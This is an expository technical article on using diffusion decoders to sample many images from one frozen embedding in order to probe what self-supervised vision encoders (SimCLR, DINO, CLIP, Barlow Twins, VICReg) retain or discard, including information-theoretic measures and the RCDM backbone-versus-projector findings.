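# Sampling many images from one frozen embedding: diffusion decoders as a test of what a vision encoder keeps and discards

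## Embeddings, diffusion models and how one vector yields many images

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the picture's embedding, and software that classifies, searches or compares images often uses it instead of the pixels. A diffusion decoder takes an embedding and generates any number of different pictures that should all have that embedding. Since about 2021, researchers have used such sets of pictures to find out what an encoder keeps and discards. If twenty pictures generated from one embedding all show a dog facing left, but each on a different lawn, the embedding seems to contain the dog's direction but not the particular lawn.

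Here f is the encoder, x is an image and h = f(x) is its embedding. The encoder is "frozen", meaning that its weights stay fixed while it is studied.

### How the encoders learn

Most of the encoders in this literature are trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. The usual method makes two altered copies of a photograph and trains the network to give both copies similar embeddings. The alterations (crops, colour shifts, blurring) are called augmentations. A network could meet this goal by giving every image the same vector, and self-supervised methods differ mainly in how they prevent that.

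SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), prevents it with comparisons. It augments images with random cropping (sometimes with a mirror flip), colour distortion and blur. The colour distortion is important because two crops of one photograph tend to have such similar colours that the network could otherwise pair them by colour alone and learn little else.

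The network itself has two parts. A backbone, by default the standard convolutional network ResNet-50, produces a vector h of 2,048 numbers. A small network on top, the projector, maps h to a shorter vector z, and the training loss applies only to z. For two copies i and j of the same picture the loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near from far, and the sum runs over every other altered copy in the batch. With the default batch of 4,096 photographs, each copy has one right partner and 8,190 wrong ones. The loss is low only when the right partner is much the closest, so identical vectors for everything would score badly.

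"The SimCLR embedding" can mean either of two very different vectors, the backbone's output h or the projector's output z. After training, the user discards the projector and keeps the backbone, because a linear classifier does more than 10% better on h than on z at naming the contents of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Chen and colleagues suspected that the projector discards information that the backbone keeps, so they trained small classifiers to guess how an image had been altered. When rotation was among the training augmentations, the classifiers identified which of four angles an image had been rotated by 67.6% of the time from h and 25.6% from z, where chance is 25%.

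*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains without wrong partners. DINO uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives two large crops of a picture. The student receives these and several small ones, and learns to reproduce the teacher's output for a different crop. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's and are not trained directly. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output keeps the two networks from giving the same output for every picture. DINO also has a projector, but later tasks use the backbone's output.

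CLIP learns from captions, so it is self-supervised only in a loose sense. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures paired with text. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, the two networks learn to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors and mismatched ones dissimilar vectors. A single linear map replaces the projector. Random cropping is the only augmentation, so training does not directly push CLIP to ignore colour. Training favours information that helps to pick out the right caption and does little to preserve details that captions never mention.

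None of these encoders comes with a decoder, because their losses compare vectors rather than pictures. An autoencoder, an older design, has one because its encoder and decoder are trained together to restore the input. Chen and colleagues considered generating pixels to require a lot of computation and to be perhaps unnecessary for learning good embeddings. But without a decoder, as Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) point out in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, nobody can look at what such an encoder has learned. Researchers had judged these models almost entirely by their scores on tasks such as classification, which reveal only the information that those tasks need.

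### From an embedding back to a picture

The encoder can't be run in reverse, because many images share one embedding. The preimage of an embedding h is the set of all images x with f(x) = h. It contains the original photograph and, if the encoder is invariant to mirroring, meaning that mirroring leaves the embedding the same, the mirror image. It may also contain many pixel patterns that no camera would record, which is why Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, considered only natural-looking members.

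Their own way of finding members was to search. In Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, the search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to minimise

‖f(x) − h‖² + λR(x).

The first term measures how far the picture's embedding is from the target. R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, as a crude proxy for whether the picture looks like a photograph, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Different random starts give different pictures. The two researchers showed five reconstructions from the final 1,000-number code of an image classifier and called them "practically equivalent" for the model. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the deepest layers contained several flamingos, or parts of them, at various places and sizes. When they made λ much smaller, the pictures still matched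 the code accurately but barely resembled natural images.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the picture from h in one pass. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original. Reconstruction takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the pixel search. But the output that minimises squared error is the average of all images that could have produced h, weighted by how likely each one is. If h doesn't specify whether a dog faces left or right, the decoder blurs the two together. Dosovitskiy and Brox read the blur as a measure of invariance, which is fair, though a blur does not show what the alternatives were. Their 2016 decoder used adversarial training, in which another network learns to distinguish the decoder's output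 from real pictures, but it still returned one image per embedding, as Bordes and colleagues note.

The two methods gave conflicting results on versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The pixel search lost the colours and positions of objects at the higher layers, but the trained decoder roughly recovered both, even from the last layer. The decoder receives only h, so it could not recover the colours of particular photographs so well unless h carried information about them. The pixel search had therefore made the network look more invariant than it was, presumably because a change of colour moves the vector only a little and the search stops short of an exact match. Variety among reconstructions is weak evidence of lost information when the reconstruction method can miss information that the vector retains.

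An ideal method would return a sharp, different image each time, with each kind of image appearing in proportion to its probability. It would do this by drawing samples from p(x|h), the distribution of natural images x whose embedding is h. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) built such a sampler from invertible neural networks in *Making Sense of CNNs*. Bordes and colleagues built theirs, the Representation-Conditional Diffusion Model (RCDM), from a diffusion model.

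### Diffusion, step by step

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and then generates new ones by starting from noise alone. The version that most later work builds on is that of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins by spoiling a training image x₀ with random noise:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

Here ε is the noise, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution for each pixel value. The time step t runs from 1 to T = 1,000. On a fixed schedule, ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x₁ is nearly clean and x₁₀₀₀ retains less than one per cent of the original contrast.

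Each training step picks an image, a random t and a random ε, computes xₜ, and has a network ε_θ with weights θ predict ε from xₜ and t. It then adjusts θ to reduce the squared error. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because the equation above gives either one from the other. When t is small, the network only has to remove slight noise, but when t is large, little of the image remains, so the network has to rely on what images usually look like.

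Generation runs backwards. It starts with pure noise as x_T and repeats, for t = T down to 1,

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [ xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ] + σₜz,

where αₜ = ᾱₜ/ᾱₜ₋₁ (with ᾱ₀ = 1), z is fresh noise (zero at the last step) and σₜ is a fixed constant. In words: subtract a little of the predicted noise, rescale, add a little new noise, and predict again. Coarse structure settles first and detail later, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*.

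To make a decoder out of this, the network receives the embedding as a third input. The training loss becomes

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, h)‖².

E is the average over training images x₀, time steps t and noise draws ε, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences over all pixel values. xₜ is the noisy image, and h = f(x₀) is the embedding of the clean one. Training updates only θ, keeps the encoder f frozen and needs no labels.

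This should yield samples from p(x|h) because the network learns the conditional score, which is the gradient of log p(xₜ|h). The score gives the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable among noisy versions of images with embedding h. The prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, so the ideal network outputs the average noise given xₜ and h, and dividing that average by −√(1 − ᾱₜ) gives the score. This equality is not obvious from the loss, which involves only noise on single images, and practitioners used the method for a while before Batzolis, Schönlieb and colleagues (2021) published a proof in *Conditional Image Generation with Score-Based Diffusion Models*.

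The other half of the argument is a 1982 theorem by Anderson, which *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) applied to image generation. Given the score at every noise level, one can run the noising process backwards, and the reversed process ends in the distribution the forward process started from. With the conditional score, that distribution is p(x|h).

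The same reasoning explains why diffusion samples are not blurry. At the first step of generation, xₜ is almost pure noise, and the ideal network's estimate of the clean image is the average of all images compatible with h. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder outputs this average. The diffusion sampler takes only a small step towards it, and the random noise moves the result slightly closer to some of the compatible images than to others. The next estimate is an average over a narrower range of images. After a thousand such steps, the dog faces either left or right, and a new run with new noise may give a different result.

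All this assumes a perfect network. *Forward-Value Discretization* (2026) explains that real sampling is approximate because the score is an estimate and the starting noise only approximates a fully noised image. Training data is also finite, and Bordes and colleagues observe that the training set usually holds just one image for any given h. A network that fitted the training set perfectly would return that image every time. "Perfectly trained" must therefore mean perfect for natural images in general, and the variety in actual samples depends on how the network generalises between neighbouring embeddings.

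### Reading a set of samples

Bordes and colleagues embedded one photograph of an animal with several self-supervised encoders, including SimCLR and DINO, and generated seven images from each embedding. When the decoder received the backbone's embedding, the seven images differed little and shared even the animal's pose and its size in the frame. When a decoder trained on the projector's embeddings generated the images, they varied much more, preserving the general content of the photograph but not its context.

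They concluded that the embedding contains whatever all the samples share and lacks whatever varies greatly among them. Rombach and colleagues had already described their own sampler in nearly the same terms. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, reasoned similarly about a diffusion decoder for CLIP. Its variations on a surreal painting kept the clock and the style while less essential details changed.

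Under this inference, called the invariance reading, the encoder has kept an attribute such as colour or pose if it stays the same across samples from p(x|h), and discarded it if it varies. The reading holds only under certain conditions, partly because a decoder also fills in what it has learned about images in general. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this in 2015, when their network gave grass and trees the right colour from features computed on greyscale pictures.

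## What constant and varying attributes can show in principle

The invariance reading rests on two inferences, that an attribute which varies across samples was discarded and that one which stays fixed was encoded. They need different evidence. Suppose a perfect decoder samples exactly from p(x|h), and the attribute is the colour of the main object. Two samples that differ in colour are enough to show that colour cannot be determined from h with certainty, because they are natural images of different colours that share the embedding h. The claim that h does fix the colour is about every natural image with that embedding, so samples that all have the same colour are consistent with the claim but cannot prove it.

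Real decoders are imperfect, and their faults can make attributes vary or stay fixed for reasons that have nothing to do with the encoder.

### Decoders that use too little of the embedding, or vary too little

The inference from "this attribute varies across samples" to "the encoder discarded it" is valid only if the decoder uses everything in h. A decoder that ignored h would produce random photographs, and every attribute would vary however rich the embedding was. In practice, a decoder could plausibly ignore part of h. In the RCDM of Bordes and colleagues, a trained layer reduces the 2,048 numbers of h to 512 before they reach the denoising network, and anything lost there can't influence the picture. Training also encourages the decoder to use h only as far as it helps predict noise in pixels, so using an attribute that affects few pixels, such as the direction of a person's gaze, reduces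 the loss very little. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem for fine detail. When little noise remains, errors are already small and the training signal is weak, so a network of limited size can fall short of the best possible prediction.

We can detect an underfitted decoder of this kind by passing its samples back through the encoder. If a sample's embedding is far from h, the sample doesn't belong to the preimage, so its colour is not evidence about h.

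The opposite fault, too little variety, undermines the inference "fixed, so encoded", and re-encoding does not reveal it. The training set usually has only one image per embedding, and a decoder that fits the set too closely will copy that image. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, found that samples can also lack variety when the input is new. Their diffusion models generated 32×32-pixel faces from much smaller versions of the same photographs. With 8×8-pixel inputs from the training set, the samples copied the training photographs. With 8×8-pixel inputs from new photographs, the samples were new faces that matched the input but were nearly identical to one another. An otherwise identical model that received only 2×2 pixels gave varied samples in both cases.

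Kim and Lee call the near-identical new samples "malign generalization". They also analysed a simplified network with one layer of fixed random weights and one trained layer. As the network gets wider, it predicts the average picture for each condition more accurately, and the spread of its predictions around that average shrinks towards zero.

A decoder with Kim and Lee's fault would exaggerate the contrast between the near-uniform backbone samples and the varied projector samples, because the fault is worse when the condition is more informative. It is unclear how far RCDM has this fault, since Kim and Lee studied small faces and a different kind of condition. Bordes and colleagues ruled out plain copying by looking up the nearest training pictures and by decoding photographs unlike anything in the training set. These checks do not rule out malign generalization, in which the samples are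 new but still lack variety.

A diffusion model can copy its training pictures even when the condition doesn't describe them. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), a model was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a unique arbitrary label for each picture. Within 8,000 passes through the data, more than 95% of its samples were copies. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports a related effect with conditions taken from an encoder. It grouped CIFAR-10 pictures by their embeddings from DINOv2, a successor of DINO, and retrained a diffusion model with the group as its condition. Finer groups widened the gap between the model's performance on training pictures and on new ones. Anyone interpreting samples should therefore start from photographs outside the decoder's training set and be wary of guidance, which increases fidelity to the condition but reduces variety.

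### A fruit encoder that ignores colour

Even a perfect decoder can mislead when attributes are correlated in the data. Suppose half of all pictures show a banana and half show an apple. Half of the apples are red and half are green, while 95% of the bananas are yellow and 5% are green. An encoder records only the kind of fruit, so h has two possible values.

If we draw ten samples from the banana embedding, all ten are yellow with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. In most such experiments, we would therefore conclude under the invariance reading that the encoder keeps colour, although the encoder never reads colour. Ten samples from the apple embedding share one colour only about once in 500 experiments, so we would almost always conclude that the same encoder discards colour.

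Both conclusions are inaccurate, and entropy can measure by how much. The entropy of an attribute A, H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a)), is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. Across all the fruit, 47.5% is yellow, 27.5% green and 25% red, so the entropy of colour is 1.52 bits. Once the kind of fruit is known, 0.29 bits of uncertainty about colour remain for a banana and 1 bit for an apple, or 0.64 on average. Subtracting this average from 1.52 gives 0.88 bits, which is the mutual information I(A;h) between colour and embedding. So the embedding carries more than half of the colour information, all of it through the kind of fruit.

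The apple embedding contributes to this total even though its samples visibly vary in colour, because none of them is yellow, while nearly half the fruit is. A set of samples is informative about an attribute to the extent that its mix of values differs from the mix in the data at large. Ten yellow bananas would be more informative if bananas were usually red than if almost every banana were yellow, and we can't distinguish these cases from the samples alone. Random photographs, or samples from the same decoder with h removed, can serve as the comparison.

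The number of samples matters too. If the alternative value of an attribute has probability p under a perfect decoder, n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with seeing no variation, at the usual 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the seven images per embedding that Bordes and colleagues displayed, the limit p is 35%. An attribute could take another value in a third of all natural images with that embedding, and all seven samples could still show the same value. The limit falls to 26% with ten samples, below 5% with 59 and below 1% with 299, provided none of the samples is an exception.

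A viewer who scans the samples for anything that stays constant is even more likely to mistake chance agreement for encoded information. Suppose a picture has twenty attributes and each would take a different value 10% of the time. The probability that a given attribute stays the same across seven samples is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so on average nearly ten of the twenty would look encoded. Drawing more samples is easy and fixes this problem, but it doesn't help if the decoder lacks variety, because a thousand near-identical samples provide hardly more evidence than one.

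### Dependence and invariance

Recolouring a photograph of a yellow banana green does not change the fruit encoder's embedding, because the picture still shows a banana. The encoder is therefore invariant to colour, even though its output is statistically dependent on colour, by 0.88 bits. Samples from p(x|h) reveal this dependence by showing which attributes go with the embedding in the distribution the decoder has learned. Editing the picture and re-encoding it shows whether the encoder responds to the attribute itself.

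The literature sometimes uses one word for both. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call an embedding invariant to a variable n if the two share no information, I(h;n) = 0. For transformations such as rotations, they give the condition f(g·x) = f(x), meaning that applying the transformation g leaves the embedding the same. They apply the term to nuisances, variables that affect the picture but are independent of the task y. For an embedding that retains all the picture's information about the task, they prove that

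I(h;n) ≤ I(h;x) − I(x;y).

When the task is to identify the kind of fruit, both terms on the right are 1 bit, so the fruit embedding can contain no information about any nuisance. If lighting is independent of the kind of fruit, samples will vary in lighting exactly as photographs in general do. The theorem does not cover colour, because colour is not independent of the kind of fruit, and the two definitions give different answers for such attributes. These attributes are common in photographs, where polar bears are usually on snow and the sky is usually at the top.

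An attribute can also vary across samples even though the embedding depends on it. Suppose that apples are equally likely to be red or green, and that their stalks are equally likely to point left or right, independently of colour. An encoder outputs h = 1 for a red apple with its stalk to the left or a green one with its stalk to the right, and h = 0 otherwise. Half the samples from h = 1 are red and half are green, so under the invariance reading we would conclude that the encoder discards colour. The mutual information between colour and embedding is indeed zero, but recolouring any apple from red to green, or the reverse, changes its embedding. The samples share a pairing of colour and stalk direction, which a viewer who checks one attribute at a time will miss.

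Fawkes and Evans (2023) use this construction, with coin flips in place of apples, in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, which studies what statistical independence can reveal about the effect of an intervention. They prove that if changing a variable never changes the output, the two are independent given their common causes. In the fruit example, h gives no further information about colour once the kind is known. The converse fails, because no set of independences limits how often an intervention would change the output.

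If an attribute varies across samples, it can't be determined from h alone, but the encoder may still be sensitive to it. Intervention tests are better evidence of invariance, but they require someone to think of the attribute beforehand and edit it without changing anything else. An edited image, such as one of a bright blue banana, may also be so unlike the encoder's training images that the encoder's response to it is a poor guide to its response to ordinary fruit. Samples are more useful for finding attributes that nobody thought to test.

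### Measuring the information

Counting colours works for fruit because the attribute has three values. For whole pictures, the total information in an embedding is I(X;h) = H(X) − H(X|h), where X stands for a random natural image and H(X|h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. Nobody can compute H(X|h) directly, but any decoder that assigns a probability q(x|h) to each picture gives a bound:

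I(X;h) ≥ H(X) + E log q(x|h),

where E is the average over real pictures and their embeddings. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, trace it to work by Barber and Agakov in 2003. The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, from the true p(x|h) to the decoder's q(x|h). It is never negative and vanishes for a perfect decoder.

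The bound has an advantage over looking at samples because it depends on the probability the decoder gives to real pictures. For example, a fruit decoder that produces only a colour instead of a picture might have too little variety and make bananas yellow 99.9% of the time. Ten banana samples would almost certainly all be yellow. But one real banana in twenty is green, and the decoder gives green a probability of only 0.001. The penalty for each green banana is log₂(1/0.001), about 10 bits, which lowers the estimate from 0.88 bits to 0.77. Both faults of decoders therefore make the information look smaller than it is, and a decoder that ignores h gets a bound of zero at best.

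H(X) is unknown for photographs, but it is the same for every encoder, so one can still compare how much information two embeddings carry about X, as Poole and colleagues note. The comparison assumes the two decoders are about equally good, because an embedding that is merely harder to decode will seem to contain less.

A diffusion model doesn't output q(x|h), but its denoising errors contain the same information. The link goes back to a 2005 theorem by Guo and colleagues. Add noise to a picture at signal-to-noise ratio γ, so that z = √γ · x + ε, and let mmse(γ) be the smallest mean squared error with which any method can recover x from z. As γ grows, the information between x and z grows at the rate ½ mmse(γ). Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, extended this to single pictures and obtained an exact formula for log p(x) in terms of the error of the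 ideal denoiser. The formula holds just as well for log p(x|h), with a denoiser that also receives h. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over pictures gives

I(X;h) = ½ ∫₀^∞ [mmse(γ) − mmse(γ|h)] dγ,

in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The information is half the area between two error curves, one for denoising without the embedding and one for denoising with it.

A single-pixel image makes a good check. Suppose its brightness is normally distributed with variance 1, and knowing h reduces the variance to ¼. The ideal errors are then 1/(1 + γ) without h and 1/(4 + γ) with it. Half the area between these curves is ½ ln 4 nats (about 0.69), or exactly 1 bit. This is correct because each bit of information about a normal variable halves its standard deviation, which here falls from 1 to ½.

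In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the identity to captions and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Because squared error is a sum over pixels, they could split the information into a map of the image regions that a given word informs. They could also measure what the word adds to the rest of the caption. The same calculation works with an image embedding instead of a caption. They warn that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because real networks exceed the ideal error and the errors with and without h enter with opposite signs. The information looks too small if the denoiser with h is underfitted, and too large if the one without h is.

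For optimal denoisers, the area between the curves also equals the average squared distance between the two denoisers' guesses. *MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, which is less noisy and can't turn negative. Its best version succeeded on 39 of 40 artificial problems with known answers, compared with 35 for an earlier diffusion-based estimator. On problems with true values from 10 to 15, the squared-distance form gave estimates that were too low, because the networks' smoothed guesses lie closer together than ideal ones would. This underestimate matters for images because an embedding that singled out one picture among a million would already carry 13.8 nats.

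None of these totals shows which attributes an embedding contains, and adding up the information about each attribute counts any overlap twice. The fruit embedding holds 0.88 bits about colour and 1 bit about kind, but only 1 bit altogether. Pan and colleagues avoid this double counting by adding attributes in sequence. They give a denoiser the class of an image, then a mask of the object's outline, then its edges, and record how much each addition lowers the error at each noise level. In models that work directly on pixels, the outline had an earlier and stronger effect than the class. As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the share assigned to each attribute depends on the order in which the attributes are added. In the fruit example, taking kind first leaves nothing for colour, while taking colour first gives it 0.88 bits and leaves 0.12 for kind. Recolouring the banana can show which order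 reflects what the encoder responds to, which no calculation on the samples alone can do.

### Encoders that discard nothing

If an encoder is one-to-one, meaning that no two pictures share an embedding, then every preimage holds a single picture, the encoder has no exact invariances, and a perfect decoder would return the original photograph each time. An ordinary encoder could be one-to-one on actual photographs, because telling a trillion of them apart takes only 40 bits and an embedding of 2,048 32-bit floating-point numbers has 65,536. It can't be one-to-one over all possible grids of pixels, because a 224×224 colour picture takes up about 1.2 million bits.

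Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) show in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if each unit's output strictly increases with its input, then for almost any choice of weights the network gives every picture in a finite collection its own embedding. I(X;h) then equals H(X) whatever the network has learned. If pictures vary continuously, I(X;h) is infinite, as in the one-pixel example, where the area between the curves grows without limit as h narrows the variance towards zero. In practice rounding keeps the value finite, and *GILBO* (2018) gives an upper limit of 26 bits per dimension for ordinary floating-point numbers. The theorem doesn't apply to ResNet-50, whose units turn all negative inputs into zero, so ResNet-50 may give different pictures exactly the same embedding.

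A classifier can perform well without giving different images the same embedding, at least until its last step. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes an image classifier that is one-to-one up to its final averaging step. Its error rate on ImageNet was 24.7%, the same as a standard ResNet-50's, though it had about seven times as many parameters. A version close to ResNet-50 in size had an error rate of 26.7%. The network shrinks many differences between images instead of deleting them. Its exact inverse works but is extremely sensitive in some directions, so a tiny error in the embedding can produce a very different image.

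Language models offer a close parallel. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that the final internal vector of a standard language model almost surely differs for every input text, even after training. The vector therefore contains the whole text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) places the difficulty in computing the text efficiently.

Such encoders trivially keep the colour, so the useful question is whether it can be recovered at a stated precision. Goldfeld and colleagues make this question well defined by adding noise of a fixed size to the network's internal values, so that information counts only if it survives the noise. On handwritten digits, a network with noise of standard deviation 0.05 made about 50 errors, as many as the network without noise, but with noise of 0.5 it made 2,200. The classifier did not depend on the finest variations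 in its internal values, however much information about the input they might hold. By the same logic, an encoder is invariant to colour at a given precision if recolouring moves the embedding by less than the noise.

Precision is one limit on recovery, and the ability of whoever does the recovering is another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains everything the plain text does, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns next to nothing. Their measure, V-information, therefore names the reader. V is a set of permitted predictors, and the usable information about an attribute is the amount by which the best predictor in V improves when it receives h:

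I_V(h → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|h).

H_V(A) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve without h, and H_V(A|h) is the lowest with h. V-information is the first minus the second. If V includes every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary Shannon mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it measures what a linear probe can find. A probe is a small classifier trained on frozen embeddings to predict an attribute. Processing h can increase V-information, as decryption does, but it can never increase Shannon mutual information.

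A diffusion decoder, like a linear probe, can recover only some of the information in the embedding h. Its architecture and training determine which attributes it recovers and how precisely, without anyone having chosen these limits. A linear probe may therefore detect an attribute that varies across the decoder's images, or miss one that the decoder renders faithfully, and both results can be correct. The two methods of inverting AlexNet gave results for colour that differed in this way.

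## The first diffusion decoder for self-supervised encoders: backbone against projector

Self-supervised training rewards embeddings that stay the same when a picture is cropped or recoloured. The loss applies to the output of the projector, which users discard after training, so it was unclear how much of this invariance the backbone shares. Bordes and colleagues built RCDM in 2021 to make such embeddings visible, and revised their paper in 2022. Its main finding is that most of the invariance is in the projector.

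### How RCDM works

RCDM modifies the Ablated Diffusion Model (ADM), an image generator that Dhariwal and Nichol published in 2021. ADM's denoising network is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the noisy picture in stages to a coarse grid of features, its second half enlarges the grid back to full size, and shortcuts carry fine detail from the first half to the second. Each stage consists of residual blocks, small groups of layers that add their output to their input.

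A U-Net has no obvious place for a vector of 2,048 numbers. When Dhariwal and Nichol wanted ADM to sharpen a small picture, they enlarged the small picture and stacked it on the noisy one as extra colour channels. Doing the same with an embedding would add 2,048 channels at full size, which takes too much memory. Bordes and colleagues instead fed the embedding in through the network's normalisation layers. A trained layer first turns h into a vector v of 512 numbers. In each residual block, conditional batch normalisation then changes every feature u to

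u′ = γ(v) · (u − μ)/σ + β(v).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of u's channel over the current batch of pictures, and γ and β are trained functions of v that give one number per channel. The embedding therefore turns some channels up and others down by the same amount at every position, so information in h about where a dog stands can affect the picture only through channels that depend on position.

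This way of giving h to the decoder could in principle lose information that another would preserve. Bordes and colleagues tried one alternative, adding a linear function of h to the vector that encodes the time step t. With embeddings from DINO's backbone, the samples looked much the same under both methods.

ADM can also take a class label as input, or use the gradient of a classifier to steer each denoising step (a form of guidance). RCDM does neither. If the decoder received the label "golden retriever", every sample would show a golden retriever whether or not the encoder had recorded the breed.

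Each kind of embedding needs its own decoder, so Bordes and colleagues released nine, all with the same architecture. Eight are for the backbones and projectors of DINO, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg, and the ninth is for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. Like DINO, Barlow Twins and VICReg train without wrong partners. Barlow Twins prevents identical outputs by penalising numbers in the embedding that duplicate one another, and VICReg also requires each number to vary from picture to picture. Because the nine decoders share an architecture, differences between their samples should come from the embeddings, though some decoders may have trained better than others.

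IC-GAN, an earlier generator, also accepted self-supervised embeddings, but it was poorly suited to this purpose. For each embedding, it learns to generate images from a neighbourhood of up to 50 training images with similar embeddings. Its samples therefore vary partly because the neighbours differ in ways the encoder can detect. RCDM trains on each embedding with only the image that produced it.

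To check realism, Bordes and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures from slightly noised embeddings of training photographs and measured their FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower is better, and RCDM scored 19.0, compared with 20.8 for IC-GAN and 26.8 for ADM. A few pictures had obvious errors, including a two-headed dog and a cross between an elephant and a horse. A good FID suggests that the pictures are realistic, but it doesn't show that one embedding produces varied pictures. The 10,000 pictures come from many embeddings, so they would look varied even if each embedding always gave the same picture.

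### Near-copies from the backbone, loose variations from the projector

In the comparison of seven samples per embedding, which covered all four self-supervised methods, only the backbone samples kept the animal's pose and size. A second figure by Bordes and colleagues, with nine samples per embedding, shows differences between the methods. Samples from DINO's backbone varied little, while those from SimCLR's and VICReg's varied noticeably more. Some of the projector samples changed class, showing a different kind of animal from the one in the photograph. Samples from the ResNet-50 trained on labels varied more than those from the self-supervised backbones, especially in their backgrounds, but less than those from the projectors.

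Barlow Twins is an exception. Bordes and colleagues saw little difference between samples from its backbone and samples from its projector, except that the projector responded less to colour. Its projector outputs 8,192 numbers, more than the backbone's 2,048, whereas DINO's outputs 256 and SimCLR's 128. Vector length may therefore be part of the reason that samples varied widely for the DINO and SimCLR projectors but not for the Barlow Twins projector. Training projectors of different widths with the same loss would test this.

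Bordes and colleagues compared these impressions with the accuracy of linear probes trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Probes on the four backbones classified 69.1% to 74.8% of pictures correctly, and probes on the projectors 61.2% to 64.9%. For each encoder, accuracy fell by 8 to 10 percentage points from backbone to projector. The backbone scores agree well with published ones, which *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) lists as 75.3% for DINO and 73.2% for both Barlow Twins and VICReg.

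Bordes and colleagues describe the samples and the probe scores as correlated. Both are worse for the projector than for the backbone, but not by matching amounts. For Barlow Twins, probe accuracy falls from 72.6% on the backbone to 62.9% on the projector, as large a drop as for the other encoders, yet the samples hardly change. The decoder, a large nonlinear network, can use information that a linear probe misses. The Barlow Twins projector may keep most of the backbone's information in a form that is harder for a linear classifier to use. If so, the ten-point drop in accuracy does not measure how much information the projector discards.

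A probe on the projector's output is right more than 60% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the output must contain a great deal of class information. The samples that change class come from one photograph, and they show only that the class was uncertain for that image.

Bordes and colleagues also took the ImageNet validation photographs that a linear probe classified with the most and the least confidence, and decoded their embeddings. Each high-confidence embedding gave samples from a single class, while each low-confidence one gave samples from several. We'd expect this if the probe and the decoder respond to the same information. However, the two groups of photographs differ in other ways too. The high-confidence ones are probably typical, uncluttered examples of their class, which would make them easier to decode in any case.

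### Editing the photograph before encoding it

A second experiment tests invariance directly. Bordes and colleagues made edited copies of a photograph, encoded each copy and drew samples from each embedding (three in the main figure). If the encoder is invariant to an edit, samples from the edited copy should look like samples from the original. They used the backbones of DINO and SimCLR and, in the appendix, compared these with the projectors.

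| Edit | Samples from the backbone | Samples from the projector |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical shift | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| Zooming in or out | Object size changes to match | Object size changes to match, most clearly for DINO |
| Conversion to greyscale | Samples turn grey | Samples do not turn grey |
| Colour change | Background colours change to match | Background colours mostly do not match |

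Colour distortion and greyscale conversion are standard augmentations in self-supervised training, and random cropping changes the apparent size of objects. Bordes and colleagues concluded that the backbones are not really invariant to many of the augmentations used to train them. Training can still succeed, because the loss doesn't compare the backbone's outputs directly. The backbone can keep colour as long as the projector can remove it.

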